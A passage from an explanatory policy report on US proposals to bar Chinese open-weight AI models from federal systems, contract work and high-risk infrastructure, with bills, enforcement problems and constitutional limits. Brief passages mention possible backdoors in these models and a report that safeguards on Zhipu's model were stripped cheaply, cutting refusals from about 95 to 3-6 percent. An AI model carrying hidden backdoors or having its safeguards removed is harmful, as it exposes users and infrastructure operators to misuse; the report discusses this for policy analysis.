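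Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked for much more in a proposal separate from the House inquiry. In a July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he noted that the Department of War already barred itself and its contractors from using DeepSeek, and he proposed extending such prohibitions to other Chinese models with "a government-wide ban on contractor use." Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* quotes his reasoning that Chinese models might contain backdoors and that auditing gave only limited assurance.

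But the select committee had favored a similar measure for more than a year. After investigating DeepSeek in April 2025, it suggested prohibiting federal agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. Procurement normally means buying, but an official can download an open-weight model such as Qwen without buying anything. A rule for these models therefore has to cover use as well as purchases, as the committees' November proposal does.

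### Twelve recommendations under five headings

The House Homeland Security Committee published the joint report with 12 recommendations in five groups. The page counts below are approximate.

| Heading | Pages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Build the American Alternative | 1 | Give companies an American open-weight model worth choosing |
| Know What Is Running | 3 | Let buyers and the government find out which models a product contains |
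| Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses | 5 | Help organizations withstand attacks |
| Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction | 1 | Penalize unauthorized distillation |
| Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies | 1 | Make the policy last and coordinate it abroad |

Press accounts of the report describe seven measures:

- a national initiative to build American open-weight models
- a standard for recording a model's provenance
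- an AI bill of materials
- a bar on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work
- a bar on Chinese models in high-risk critical infrastructure functions
- systematic government testing of Chinese models
- closer scrutiny of American firms that sell training data to Chinese developers

The initiative clearly belongs under the first heading, and the provenance standard and bill of materials belong under the second. The accounts don't say where the two bans belong. They also say almost nothing about threat sharing and defenses, although these take up nearly half of the pages. Such measures could help a bank that has never used a Chinese model, because a criminal needs only his own copy of the model to attack the bank.

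None of the seven measures would prohibit ordinary commercial use. A retailer, a hotel chain or a startup with no government work could still download Qwen and build products on it. The restrictions are much narrower than the July headlines suggested, and they fit Chan's view that a general ban would not work.

### The bar on government use

The committees want to keep Chinese models out of two kinds of government work. One is work on federal agencies' computer systems. The Department of Homeland Security had barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems a month earlier, and a bill from Moolenaar would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

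The other is contract work, which would affect far more companies. An engineering firm that designs a bridge for the Army could not use Kimi to write the design software. Whether it could use Kimi when designing a shopping mall depends on how Congress or the agencies write the rule. Smalley and IANS describe a bar on "federal contract work," which suggests that the restriction applies only to work done under the contract. Cotton's ban on "contractor use" could apply to the whole company, and a firm with a single government contract would then have to stop using Chinese models in all its work.

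The government has used the stricter design before. Under a 2018 law, agencies generally may not contract with companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. A similar bar on Chinese models would restrict much ordinary commercial use without mentioning it.

Even the narrower version could affect commercial work. A software company with both federal and private customers might have to maintain two versions of its product, one with Qwen and one without. It may find it cheaper to stop using Qwen altogether. How often this happens will depend on the price and quality of the alternatives.

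The ban would include "a narrow waiver process," according to Bot Mutiny. Neither IANS nor Smalley mentions it, and Bot Mutiny does not say who could grant a waiver or on what grounds. Some exception is necessary, because CAISI has to run Chinese models to test them, and the committees want more testing. A military contractor that studies Chinese hacking tools would also need an exception. Waivers for contractors that only need more time to replace a model would be harder to keep narrow, because many contractors could truthfully claim that need.

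### Critical infrastructure, function by function

The Homeland Security Committee urged the "removal" of Chinese open-weight models from "high-risk critical infrastructure" in the title of a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Removal implies that operators would have to take out models they already use, while a ban might apply only to new ones. Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe the restriction as covering sensitive or high-risk functions within critical infrastructure, so an electric utility could not let a Chinese model help control its substations but might still use one to answer billing questions.

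This distinction matters because the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors is very broad. It includes commercial facilities, such as hotels, and food and agriculture, which covers restaurants. A ban on whole sectors could therefore affect companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, whose known uses of Chinese models would be hard to describe as high-risk functions.

A restriction by function is also closer to what researchers had recommended for other Chinese technology. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, advised Congress to aim procurement bans at high-risk sectors, networks and uses. It also called for fully funding programs to replace Chinese equipment and for monitoring whether the bans worked. The press accounts of the November report mention neither compensation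 nor monitoring. A large company may be able to bear the cost of replacing a model, but a small water utility might have to pay a vendor to do it. Rural phone companies got public money for comparable work.

Somebody would also have to decide which functions are high-risk. A model that summarizes a power plant's maintenance records controls no equipment, but if it leaves out a warning about a valve, an engineer may make a bad decision. The evidence from CrowdStrike and Booz Allen gives more reason to worry about code for industrial systems than about summaries, though either could do harm if nobody checks it.

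### Finding out which models are in use

A provenance standard would specify what a developer must record about a model's origins. For Composer 2, a useful record would name Kimi K2.5 as the base, Moonshot as its developer and Anysphere as the company that trained it further. It would also describe the data used in each stage. Anysphere could fill in most of this, but it would have to mark part of the record "unknown" because only Moonshot knows what went into Kimi, and an American standard cannot compel Moonshot to disclose it.

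The bill of materials would give customers this information. Software companies already make similar lists of the components in their programs. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital with such lists can find the affected systems within minutes. With an AI bill of materials, the hospital could also find which of its systems use Kimi. IANS reports that the committees want buyers to be able to identify the models a product uses and trace their origins.

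The list would be much less useful if it named only the base model, since the biased version of Llama that CrowdStrike tested would appear to be purely American. A good record would also list the later training and the exact version, because a company may change the model inside a product without changing the product's name.

The press accounts do not make clear whether the bill of materials would be compulsory. Government buyers could require one as a condition of a contract, which would cover many large software companies without a new economy-wide rule. If it were voluntary, the companies that provided one would probably be mostly those with nothing they wanted to hide.

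Systematic testing would give buyers more information about the models on the list. So far, CAISI has assessed different things in different models. A regular program could run the same tests on each major release and publish the results in the same format. A company choosing between Qwen and an American model could then compare them directly if the program tested both. It should test both, because earlier studies found that some American open-weight models were as easy to jailbreak as Chinese ones.

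The computing would be cheap. Detecting an effect as small as Tibet's on R1 takes 400 answers for each description of the customer, so a search using CrowdStrike's 121 descriptions would need 48,400 answers per model. Testing one model from each of DoorDash's 25 families would take about 1.2 million answers. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, they would cost about $7,300 in total at Kimi K2.5's January price of $3 per million output tokens.

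Staff would cost far more, because people would have to guess which triggers to try, design realistic tasks, check that an automated grader is right, and repeat the work for each new version. The $50 million to $100 million a year that Yusuf Mahmood suggested for CAISI in April would pay for a serious program.

A government test of the original weights would also miss changes made to copies. Bot Mutiny reports, citing the committees, that someone reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. Cotton also pointed out that no amount of testing can rule out a well-hidden backdoor. The committees therefore propose barring the models where the stakes are highest and testing them for everyone else.

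### The American open-weight initiative

The committees put building American open-weight models first. This is the only one of the seven measures that would make switching cheaper. IANS describes it as a national effort to develop models that companies can download and adapt. The press accounts give no budget and do not say whether the government would pay for computing, fund developers directly or mainly promote models that companies already make. Congress was already considering a bill to encourage use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

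Such a program had become less urgent by December, after Amazon released Ergo, but a company can stop publishing its weights at any time. Public money could make the supply steadier. It could also pay for small models for narrow jobs such as summarizing calls. Many businesses need models like these, which attract less attention than those near the top of the rankings.

The initiative is in tension with the committees' warning about hacking. They object that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model because its weights are public, but the safeguards on an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as easy to remove. The committees could reduce this problem by having developers leave out the most dangerous skills or give strong hacking models only to vetted defenders. Either choice would make the American model less attractive to some current users of Chinese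 models.

### What Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash would have to change

Airbnb could keep its assistant, which answers guests and hosts, because it is not part of a federal system and tasks such as moving a booking are not high-risk infrastructure functions. The company would mainly need a good record of which version of Qwen it uses, how it has adapted the model and which provider runs it. Much of this should be in the documents Airbnb gave the committees.

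Airbnb told CNBC in July that its AI activity ran "overwhelmingly" on American models, Outlook India reported. If so, moving the assistant and the summarizer to an American model might not be a large change, although both are heavily used. None of the seven measures would force Airbnb to switch. But if a government agency booked its employees' travel through Airbnb, those guests' questions might count as contract work.

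Composer 2 is the hardest of the three cases. If a company used it to write payroll software for a federal agency, that would be contract work, so the bar would apply if Composer 2 counts as a Chinese model. Anysphere, an American company, built Composer 2 from Kimi and changed all of its roughly one trillion weights. But the chairmen wrote in their foreword that adapted models pass on the original's training and behavior, so they would presumably want the bar to cover Composer 2.

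A workable rule would need to define how much a model must change before it no longer counts as Chinese. One possible measure is the base model's share of the total computing power used in training, which was only about a quarter for Composer 2, but a company could easily manipulate this by paying for further training that changes very little. A rule that covered every descendant of a Chinese model would be simpler to apply, but it would treat a heavily rebuilt model the same as an unmodified download.

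If the bar did apply, the contractor could obtain a waiver or switch the payroll project from Composer 2 to an American model. To keep the business, Anysphere would have to tell customers about Kimi and give them a reliable way to exclude it. Anysphere could also rebuild Composer on an American base, but it would have to repeat most of the training. The code Composer 2 had already written would remain in the payroll system whatever the contractor did, so the agency might want to review it separately.

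The company's new owner makes the difference between the committees' proposal and Cotton's especially clear. SpaceX launches satellites for the US military and flies astronauts for NASA. If the rule followed contract work, SpaceX could still sell a coding model built on Kimi to private customers. Under a ban that covered everything a contractor does, it would have to drop that model completely or risk its government business. (SpaceX has since rebuilt the product as Grok Build, so this may no longer be a practical problem.)

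DoorDash's internal models also appear to fall outside both bans, based on what is known about their use. A DoorDash spokesperson told CNBC in July that the company also uses American frontier and open-weight models, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash would have to add the cheaper models missing from its count of 25 families to its inventory, since a bill of materials without them would mislead customers.

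If DoorDash later took on a federal contract, such as delivering meals to government offices, it would need to check whether any Chinese model helped with the work. The one model that could take up to six months to replace would be a problem, because many contracts allow less preparation time. DoorDash would then need a temporary waiver, a grace period or a separate system for federal orders. It might reasonably start replacing the model before bidding.

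### Whether anyone could enforce the bars

Enforcement would be easy if an agency had downloaded Qwen under that name. The agency could list the files on its servers and compare their cryptographic hashes with those of the originals. But engineers routinely round a model's weights to save memory, which changes the hash completely even though the model behaves in nearly the same way.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, usually by small amounts. An expert who has both sets of weights can often recognize the base model from the overall pattern. Merging makes this harder. In a simple merge, an engineer averages the weights of two models adapted from the same base, so a weight of 0.20 in one and 0.40 in the other becomes 0.30. Merging several models and then training the result further can blur the resemblance to the base, though some may survive.

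Distillation leaves even fewer traces of the original model. A company could ask Kimi for a million worked answers and train an American model on them. The new model would contain none of Kimi's weights, and a comparison of the files would show an American base. It is unclear whether the committees would consider this a Chinese model, but a provenance record that omitted Kimi's answers would be incomplete.

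A government buyer usually cannot inspect a model's files, because companies such as Anysphere keep their finished models on their own or a provider's servers and customers see only the answers. An agency cannot rely on slips like the one that revealed Composer 2 was built on Kimi to enforce a restriction.

In practice, the government would have to rely mostly on what suppliers tell it. It could make each contractor certify that no Chinese model was used in the work and require the same promise from the contractor's own suppliers. A company that knowingly gives a false certificate to win federal money can face severe penalties, and employees who know the truth can report it. This would deter a large company with a lot to lose, but it would do much less about a contractor that doesn't know which models its suppliers' suppliers use.

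The two bars therefore depend on the provenance standard and the bill of materials. If Congress imposed the bars first, companies would have to certify things they could not reliably check. Some would sign anyway, and careful ones might avoid products whose makers could not answer their questions. A sensible order would be to introduce the records, give companies time to complete them and then apply the bars.

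The history of Chinese telecom equipment gives little reason to expect full compliance. DiMolfetta (2026), in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, reported that Chinese telecom firms had kept footholds in American networks despite years of federal crackdowns. Inspectors can find a radio or a switch by looking for it, but models are easier to disguise, so a ban on them would probably catch the obvious cases and miss many others.

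The bar could still be worthwhile, because most companies would obey a clear rule, and fewer Chinese models in federal work would mean fewer systems to fix if someone discovered a serious flaw. It is a weaker defense against a hostile supplier willing to lie, who is also the most likely to do deliberate harm.

### Objections to the proposals

Some people who use open models object to paying more for American ones. One Slashdot reader wrote in July that Qwen did what he needed on his own hardware, and that he would never pay a subscription company by the token. Another complained that American models kept flagging his work as a cybersecurity risk and blocking it. Anonymous comments can't show how common these views are, but the heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI startup Lindy had also publicly recommended Chinese models to cut costs.

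The chairmen largely accepted this complaint in their letter to DoorDash, and they offered the open-weight initiative as the remedy. The initiative resolves the complaint only if a good American model is available by the time the bans take effect, and the press accounts don't report that the bans would be delayed until one is.

The chairmen also argue that delay would cost more. IANS quoted them warning against waiting five years and then needing "another costly rip and replace effort." The argument is reasonable for a model deep inside a utility's control software, but weak for most of what DoorDash runs, which may be as easy to replace in five years as it is now.

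Remler said in July that the administration might fear harming startups that rely on Chinese models or weakening support for open-source AI in general. The committees' proposals avoid most of the direct harm, because a startup with only private customers could keep using the models. A startup might still lose a federal customer, or a large private one that has federal contracts and does not want to investigate its suppliers' models.

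Remler also expected Congress and the administration to let companies know that they would rather not see Chinese models adopted, which they can do without passing a law. A startup founder who has watched two House chairmen demand documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash may choose a more expensive model to avoid attention. The committees have no real answer to this, and discouraging the use of Chinese models may be part of what they want.

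Chinese commentators made the harshest criticisms, though they were responding to the DoorDash letter, three and a half months before the recommendations came out. Xiang Ligang, head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the inquiry was "brazen interference" in commercial decisions and could raise costs for American companies and consumers. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, called the policies behind it protectionist. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said American politicians were partly trying to protect the leading American AI companies. Global Times quoted nobody who disagreed.

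They have a point about costs. A federal contractor that gives up a cheap model will pay more if it can't find an equally cheap replacement, and it may pass the extra cost on to taxpayers. Xiang's charge of interference applies much less to Airbnb, which could keep using Qwen.

The chairmen answer the charge of protectionism by saying that Chinese developers have state support and so do not compete on ordinary terms. The bars would still help American developers by reserving government work for them and their non-Chinese rivals. But Li's claim about the leading companies does not fit well with the rest of the program, because a free American open-weight model would compete with the paid services of OpenAI and Anthropic and could take customers from them as easily as from Alibaba.

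## Laws, executive action and legal limits

A private American company with no government work may build its products on a Chinese model. The bans in force cover governments' own systems and some of their contractors. Two days before the committees published their November report, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, reported that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Officials had not punished these companies for distillation, but the government had already put Zhipu on the Entity List and Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies.

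### The bans in force

The strictest ban is in the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1532 requires the Department of War to remove from its systems and devices any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. Contractors may not use it either, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains. The secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

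Accounts of Section 1532 differ on whether it bans Chinese models other than DeepSeek's. WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service describe it as covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists only the products of DeepSeek, High Flyer and High Flyer's associates as "covered artificial intelligence" and puts other companies with certain foreign ties in a separate category. The narrower reading fits better with Senator Cotton's July letter, which described the existing ban as a ban on DeepSeek and asked for further restrictions.

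The law firm Freshfields notes that the section refers to companies on the military-company list and on a screening list that includes the Entity List. If the section is read broadly to cover those companies, a defense contractor would have to stop using Qwen and Zhipu's GLM models as well as DeepSeek's.

Even the ban on DeepSeek is unclear in scope. Freshfields notes that it extends to AI that High Flyer has "supported" and to "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer's affiliates, and warns subcontractors to pay attention. If an American startup trains DeepSeek's weights further and sells the result under a new name, a subcontractor three tiers down the supply chain may not know that the ban could apply to it.

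The Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems in October 2026. Texas, New York and Virginia had barred it from state government devices early in 2025, and other states followed. These orders govern what public employees use at work, but don't stop them from using commercial services built on Chinese models at home, such as Airbnb's Qwen assistant.

### Three bills before Congress

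None of the three main bills would forbid Airbnb to use Qwen.

| Bill | House sponsors | What it would do | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) | Gabe Evans, Republican | Promote American open models and assess foreign ones | Subcommittee approval, September 1, 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, Republicans | Name and possibly sanction companies that distill closed American models without permission | Committee approval, April 22, 2026 |
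| No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142) | John Moolenaar, Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | Bar federal agencies from using AI made by foreign adversaries | Introduction, June 25, 2025 |

Evans's bill is the closest to the committees' proposal for an American open-weight program. The Commerce Department would have to find out what keeps companies from using American open models and work with developers, including startups, to remove the obstacles. It would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks such as data exposure, censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological or chemical weapons. The department would publish a comparison of foreign and American models' adoption, cost and performance, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

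Official adoption figures would be valuable because nobody knows what share of American companies use Chinese models. The sponsor's summary mentions no money for training new models, so the bill looks like a plan to promote existing American ones. To qualify, a model must come from US persons, and models from covered nations don't count. It is unclear whether a version of Qwen that an American startup has retrained and published would qualify.

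Evans introduced the bill on August 27, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). The subcommittee approved it five days later and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, as introduced in the House by Huizenga and Moolenaar, is aimed at the Chinese developers. It would give the secretary of state 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The bill defines an attack as extracting a closed model's abilities without permission to build or improve another model, for example by using false credentials or evading a block on users in China. Investigators could infer that purpose from the pattern of requests, such as many accounts acting together while a rival model was in development.

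The State Department would then publish the attackers' names for up to five years. Officials from several agencies would vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property in the United States.

However, that vote would cover only attacks after the government finished its first assessment. The six developers that American agencies accused in September could therefore avoid the vote by stopping. The president could still sanction them for earlier attacks but wouldn't have to. The bill also protects only closed models, so copying from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which the agencies included in their accusations against Moonshot, would not count.

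Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because a president who can withhold them can use them as leverage. It also acknowledges a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. Discretion could easily let that pattern continue, since a president who wanted a trade deal with Beijing could choose not to impose sanctions.

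The bill would give American developers a confidential way to report attacks to the Commerce Department, but it would do less to help them warn one another. Just Security reports that developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. It recommends official guidance followed by a legal exemption.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A bipartisan Senate bill with nearly the same title followed on August 5 and went to the Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026).

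The No Adversarial AI Act deals with procurement. Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). A federal council that deals with risky suppliers would have 60 days to list AI made by foreign adversaries and 180 days to publish the list, and would then update it every 180 days. Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* (2025) describes exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, as long as the agency gives written notice. MeriTalk instead says the agency would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office, which would be much harder than giving notice.

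According to these summaries, the bill restricts agencies but not their contractors, so it is narrower than what the committees proposed in November. The list would work better if it named developers rather than models. Moonshot released at least two new versions of Kimi between July and November 2026, so a list of models that the council revised twice a year would often be out of date. As of April 2026, Digital Policy Alert had recorded no action on the House bill since its introduction.

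### What happens in January

Any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning, and even a 43-to-0 committee vote does not carry over.

On September 17, all 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer were still waiting to reach the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its selective tracker of AI legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

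Congress could act faster by attaching a bill to the next defense authorization act, which it almost always passes. The ban on DeepSeek became law as part of the previous act, and LawAI compares it with the ban on Huawei and ZTE, which Congress also put in a defense act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Just Security had suggested in the spring that Huizenga and Moolenaar's bill might be added to the act.

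The House elected on November 3 will reorganize its committees. The majority party chooses the chairs and so controls subpoenas. The Homeland Security Committee is permanent, but the select committee exists only because the House voted to continue it in 2025, and the new House would have to vote again to keep it.

Under a Republican majority, Garbarino and Moolenaar or their successors could resume the inquiry. Under a Democratic majority, the senior Democrats, Thompson and Khanna, would be the likely candidates for the chairs. Both have directed most of their questions to the administration, so Congress might then question the Commerce Department more and companies like DoorDash less. Under either majority, the next committees would still have the joint report and the documents that the three companies handed over.

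### A plan to make companies disclose their models

In November the administration was discussing a milder measure of its own, which Reuters described as a "name and shame" campaign. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had considered requiring American companies to disclose publicly their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

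The sources gave Airbnb as an example of a company the plan would cover, and the story's subheading also mentions DoorDash. Each company would have to post the information on its website. Airbnb responded that it used "only a limited number" of Chinese models.

Almost all the other details are undecided. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. The sources named no minimum company size or amount of use. DoorDash would give very different answers depending on whether the rule covered models customers talk to, models engineers use internally, or all 25 families it told the committees about. A rule would also have to specify whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese.

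Reuters also named no legal authority for the plan, and this may be the plan's biggest weakness. The science office advises the president and has no general power to regulate companies. The Treasury has strong powers over banks and sanctions, but those powers don't obviously let it dictate what a travel company puts on its website. The Securities and Exchange Commission can require disclosures from publicly traded companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, but not from most startups. The Commerce Department could perhaps require disclosure as a condition of allowing risky foreign technology. Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law.

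The First Amendment also limits forced disclosure. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed the government to make businesses state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. But in 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies say on their websites that their products had not been found "conflict free," meaning free of minerals that financed war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges objected that this statement made companies pass moral judgment on themselves.

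A notice that reads "This assistant uses a version of Qwen, a model developed by Alibaba" would probably survive a legal challenge because it is accurate and neutral. One that called the assistant a national security risk would be much easier to challenge. But the neutral notice may not shame companies as the administration wants, since a guest seeking a refund is unlikely to care which model handles the request.

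The committees' AI bill of materials would reach a more attentive reader than a website notice would, because a hospital's software buyer has the expertise and a reason to look. But a website notice is simpler, and Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from one on the first day.

### Three powers the executive already has

The government could act against Chinese models without waiting for Congress. The effect on a hotel chain that runs Qwen on its own servers, for example, would depend heavily on which of its main powers the government used.

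| Power | What it restricts | Likely effect on the hotel chain |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports to the listed company | Little or none |
| Blocking sanctions | Dealings in the company's property | No payments to Alibaba, and doubt about the license |
| Commerce's supply-chain power | Acquiring, installing or using risky foreign technology | Possibly an order to stop using Qwen |

The Entity List is the weakest of these measures for the purpose because it controls what Americans send to a foreign company, not what they get from it. Zhipu is on the list, but Americans can still download its models. Listing a developer would mainly burden the businesses that deal with it. According to Just Security, cloud providers, API intermediaries and platforms that host models would probably need much more careful screening. If Moonshot were added to the list, Anysphere might also need a license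 to send it unpublished technical improvements to Kimi.

Blocking sanctions prohibit Americans from paying a blocked company or dealing in property in which it has an interest. Airbnb and DoorDash pay the Chinese developers nothing, so the ban on payments would not affect them. But a developer normally owns rights in its model's weights and licenses them to users, and it is uncertain whether running those weights would count as dealing in a blocked company's property. Just Security writes that sanctions would raise "hard questions" for such firms, and recommends transition periods and general permissions to limit the disruption.

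Companies with a commercial relationship would face more immediate problems. Large users could not negotiate or pay for the separate agreements that some newer licenses require of them. The partnership between Moonshot and Fireworks AI would be at risk for the same reason.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies that it found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The administration had not imposed these sanctions by November 18. In the spring, the State Department had reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and had sent Beijing a formal message. So far the government has mostly responded with accusations and diplomacy.

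The Commerce Department's supply-chain power comes closest to a ban on use. A 2019 executive order lets the commerce secretary review transactions involving information technology from a foreign adversary, including its installation and use, and prohibit those that pose an unacceptable risk. In November 2025, Garbarino and Moolenaar joined other House Republicans in asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate adversaries' products in critical and emerging industries, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the inquiry.

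The department has used this power sparingly. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States, though existing customers could legally keep using it. A similar ban would do little about Qwen, because Alibaba sells nothing to the hotel chain and the downloaded weights need no updates. The department would have to forbid companies from using Qwen or stop American websites from offering the weights.

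A second precedent is a 2025 rule against Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars. It exempts open-source software only if people can read the full source code, and a company loses the exemption if it modifies the software for its own use without sharing the result. Open-weight models would be unlikely to qualify for the same exemption, because people cannot read weights as source code, and companies like Airbnb and Anysphere modify the models privately.

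The 2019 order and most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials," such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A company could argue that a model's freely published weights, which are a file of numbers, are informational material too. The government would answer that weights are a working part of a machine. The question is close for weights on a download site, but the argument is harder to make for a company that runs those weights in its billing system. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

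### Whether published weights are speech

The Constitution protects publishing far more strongly than commercial use. Congress would be restricting publishing if it forbade Hugging Face, an American company, to offer Qwen's weights for download. It would be restricting commercial use if it instead let anyone download and study Qwen but forbade businesses to run it in their products.

Two appeals court decisions contain most of the argument about whether computer code is protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

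Weights fit the second case better than the first, because a person can't learn a technique by reading a trillion numbers the way a programmer can by reading source code. However, researchers analyze and compare weights, and publish them with their findings. CrowdStrike could show that DeepSeek's censorship was in the model itself only because it had the weights. A ban on sharing weights would have blocked some of the best evidence the chairmen cited.

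Alibaba probably couldn't bring this First Amendment challenge, since the Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want the model weights could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it in writing. The magazine at issue was the *Peking Review*. Hugging Face or a university laboratory could rely on the same right to receive material from abroad.

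The government's best recent precedent is the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices relied on the danger that China would collect data about 170 million American users. That reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's own app and API but poorly to model weights hosted on American servers, because the committees accepted that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk to data.

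The government would therefore need other grounds for a ban on publishing weights, such as backdoors, insecure code or help for hackers. The hacking argument is probably the strongest, but a court might ask why Congress had banned only Chinese models and not American models with the same ability. Lawmakers would weaken their case if they said the ban was meant to keep out party propaganda, because courts are most suspicious of laws that target a point of view. A challenger would surely quote the chairmen's April warning about "Chinese government information controls."

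A limit on commercial use is much easier to defend, because governments routinely tell businesses which components they may not use. Airbnb could argue that its assistant's replies are speech, but it would still be free to give the same replies using another model. DoorDash would have an even weaker case for its internal code reviews.

The government has the most freedom when it chooses its own tools, so the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems should raise few constitutional problems. Banning a Chinese model such as Kimi from an electric utility's control software would regulate a private company, but only where a fault could cut off people's power. Researchers could still download Kimi to look for faults.
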